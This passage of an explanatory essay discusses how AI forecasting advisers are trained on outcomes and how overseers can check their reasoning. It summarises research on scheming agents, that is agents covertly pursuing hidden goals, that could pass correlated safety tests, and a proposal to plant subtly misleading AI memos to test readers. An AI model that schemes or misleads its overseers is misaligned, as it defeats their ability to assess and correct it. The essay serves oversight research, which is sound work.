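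Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both were more accurate than forecasters who were not held accountable. The accuracy group was more accurate than the process group, and the gap grew over time. But the process group shared knowledge more effectively, and people who read their explanations became more accurate. The group accountable for both was more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the accuracy group.

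This suggests that a ministry should score its adviser on outcomes and still require explanations that colleagues can learn from. But the tournament supplied regular results, and part of the benefit of being held accountable for accuracy probably came from learning what worked, which isn't possible for someone whose forecasts all resolve in 2029.

Developers face the same choice when they train models. They can reward a model for rationales that judges like, which teaches it to write such rationales whether or not its forecasts improve, or they can reward it for its forecasting score once the outcome is known. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 52,000 questions that other models had generated from news articles. A sample question made by the same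 method asked who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model became more accurate and better calibrated on events after its training period, and it matched much larger models of the time.

They mostly avoided yes-or-no questions because a model can get half of those right with bad reasoning, which training would then reinforce. Good reasoning also often goes unrewarded. When the skilled forecaster in the earlier example correctly raises a forecast from 30% to 40%, the event still fails to happen 60% of the time, and in those cases the forecaster scores worse than someone who stayed at 30%. The reward in that example reliably favours the better forecaster only after a few hundred questions.

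Rewarding the model only for right answers made it badly overconfident. Rewarding it only on a version of the Brier score led it to answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of cases. Combining the two rewards reduced that share to about 4%.

Other studies also found that training on outcomes improves forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several rewards that encourage honest probabilities, and every trained version had a better Brier score than the original model on 965 new questions. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), training on outcomes improved forecasts more than asking a model repeatedly and taking the median answer. Neither study compared training on outcomes with training on well-liked rationales, so they don't show how large its advantage would be.

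Better forecasts don't guarantee better explanations, because the reward depends on the probability the model gives. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, rewarding a model for a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalizes whatever happened. If a government falls, training rewards every argument that led to a high probability of its fall, including those that were right by accident. When an outcome-trained adviser's record supports its forecasts, an overseer can trust them more without trusting its memos as much.

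### When the outcome comes too late or never

Some of the ministry's questions will never resolve. If the official asks whether sanctions would bring the government down, and the ministry decides against sanctions, nobody will find out. Such questions are common in strategic advice. Others resolve only when it is too late to correct a mistake, and whether very capable AI is safe could be one of them.

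In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan to have AI agents do the research that makes their successors safe. At each stage, the research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this assessment could be compelling and badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

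Their reason is that the work includes tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous agent the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real agent. People make mistakes in such judgments, and agents trained on human feedback will learn to make mistakes that people don't notice. AI errors may also look unlike human ones, and some arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

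An assessment can fail even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the safety of the next agent but share an assumption. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. A safe agent passes all ten tests, while a scheming one passes each with a probability of one half, independently. After ten passes, the chance that it is scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then

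$$\frac{0.5 \times (0.8 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.2)}{0.5 \times (0.8 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.2) + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

A hundred more papers with the same assumption would leave the figure at about 17%, but one paper that tested the assumption could change it far more. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, much as copies of a model shared errors in the estimation experiments. They can also produce papers faster than anyone can work out how those papers depend on one another.

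In science, later experiments usually expose errors like these, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone notices. They don't measure how correlated real safety research is, and they acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Their concern becomes more serious as agents become more capable and take over more of the judgments.

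They see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on similar tasks with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over, but they would struggle to confirm that it had. Or they could break hard judgments into easier ones for people to check, as debate tries to do, but existing methods can't recombine the pieces well when their uncertainties are correlated. The paper suggests, among other things, testing agents on sets of correlated events whose outcomes are known, which would at least show whether they can combine such evidence.

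Forethought approaches the problem through forecasting. Short-range forecasts supply enough results to train an AI on directly. Forecasts of one to twelve months supply fewer, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning tend to succeed. At longer ranges, where results are unavailable, people would have to guide the AI using what they had learned from the one-to-twelve-month forecasts. Forethought wants those lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, in a form people can understand, so that they can judge whether the lessons should still apply at longer ranges.

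It also proposes testing the people who read an AI's advice. One team would make the advice on medium-range questions as subtly misleading as possible, and others would use it to make forecasts. If their forecasts were terrible, overseers should assume a scheming AI could also mislead them about longer-range questions. The ministry could run a small version by asking a contractor to plant misleading memos among real ones about events whose outcomes will be known in six months.

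A later article, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, warns that once AI does much of the work of building such tools, developers could optimise a tool for something close to truth, such as how satisfying people find its answers, and be unable to detect the difference. People might also come to rely on a mediocre tool early and keep using it because it recommends itself. The article suggests making tools open to inspection and having organisations with better incentives evaluate them publicly. It expects forecasting to be one of the easier cases, since tools can build a track record, but very long-range forecasts may share the problems of fields where nobody can check the answer.

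These are proposals, and the central one works only if reasoning that succeeds over twelve months also succeeds over ten years. Past-casting could test that for some political questions, but not for the first AI system capable of taking over, because there is no earlier case.

### Why an overseer should still ask for reasons

The figure of 85% alone would give the official nothing to inspect. The memo can be useful for what it contains, even if its quality hardly changes the odds that its forecast is accurate.

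The simplest use of linked sources is to catch errors. If the memo links to a poll cited in support of a forecast, the official can find out that the poll is two years old or covers another country. This lowers confidence in the forecast even if the poll didn't actually produce it, because it shows that the adviser makes such mistakes. A list of the main facts with links to their original sources is enough for this, and much quicker to check than nine pages of argument.

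Reasons can also show what would change the forecast. In the earlier example, the adviser put the chance of a fall at 90% with an early election and 40% without one, which implied a forecast of 65%. Learning for certain whether there will be an early election would move that forecast by 25 points, to 90% or 40%, so the official knows to watch for one. If lower inflation would move it by only two points, there is little reason to commission a study of inflation.

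Prose alone often fails to change a reader's estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 project on the risk of human extinction from AI, worried experts and sceptical superforecasters identified the questions behind their disagreement. They estimated how much each answer would teach them and how much it would narrow the gap between the two sides. Afterwards, the sceptics had raised their estimate of the risk only from 0.1% to 0.12%. They may have been right to change so little, since they had probably heard the arguments before. But a list of disagreements also gives a reader much less to work with than a model whose numbers they can change.

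Suppose the adviser supplies its model, and the official learns that the cabinet has settled its quarrel. The official lowers the chance of an early election from 50% to 20% and gets

$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 50\%$$

without having to ask for another memo. A colleague who thinks that 40% is too high for a government that avoids an early election can change that number instead. Another ministry can use the same structure for a neighbouring country. None of them has to accept the adviser's 85%, and all of them can see exactly where they disagree with it.

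A model like this can be as wrong as any other argument, and its equations may make it look more rigorous than it is. Its advantage is that some of its parts can be checked sooner than the whole. The ministry will know before the end of 2029 whether there is an early election, and can then score the adviser's 50% forecast. When advice depends on a question that can never be settled, such as whether sanctions would have worked, these smaller forecasts may be the only part of the case that anyone can score.
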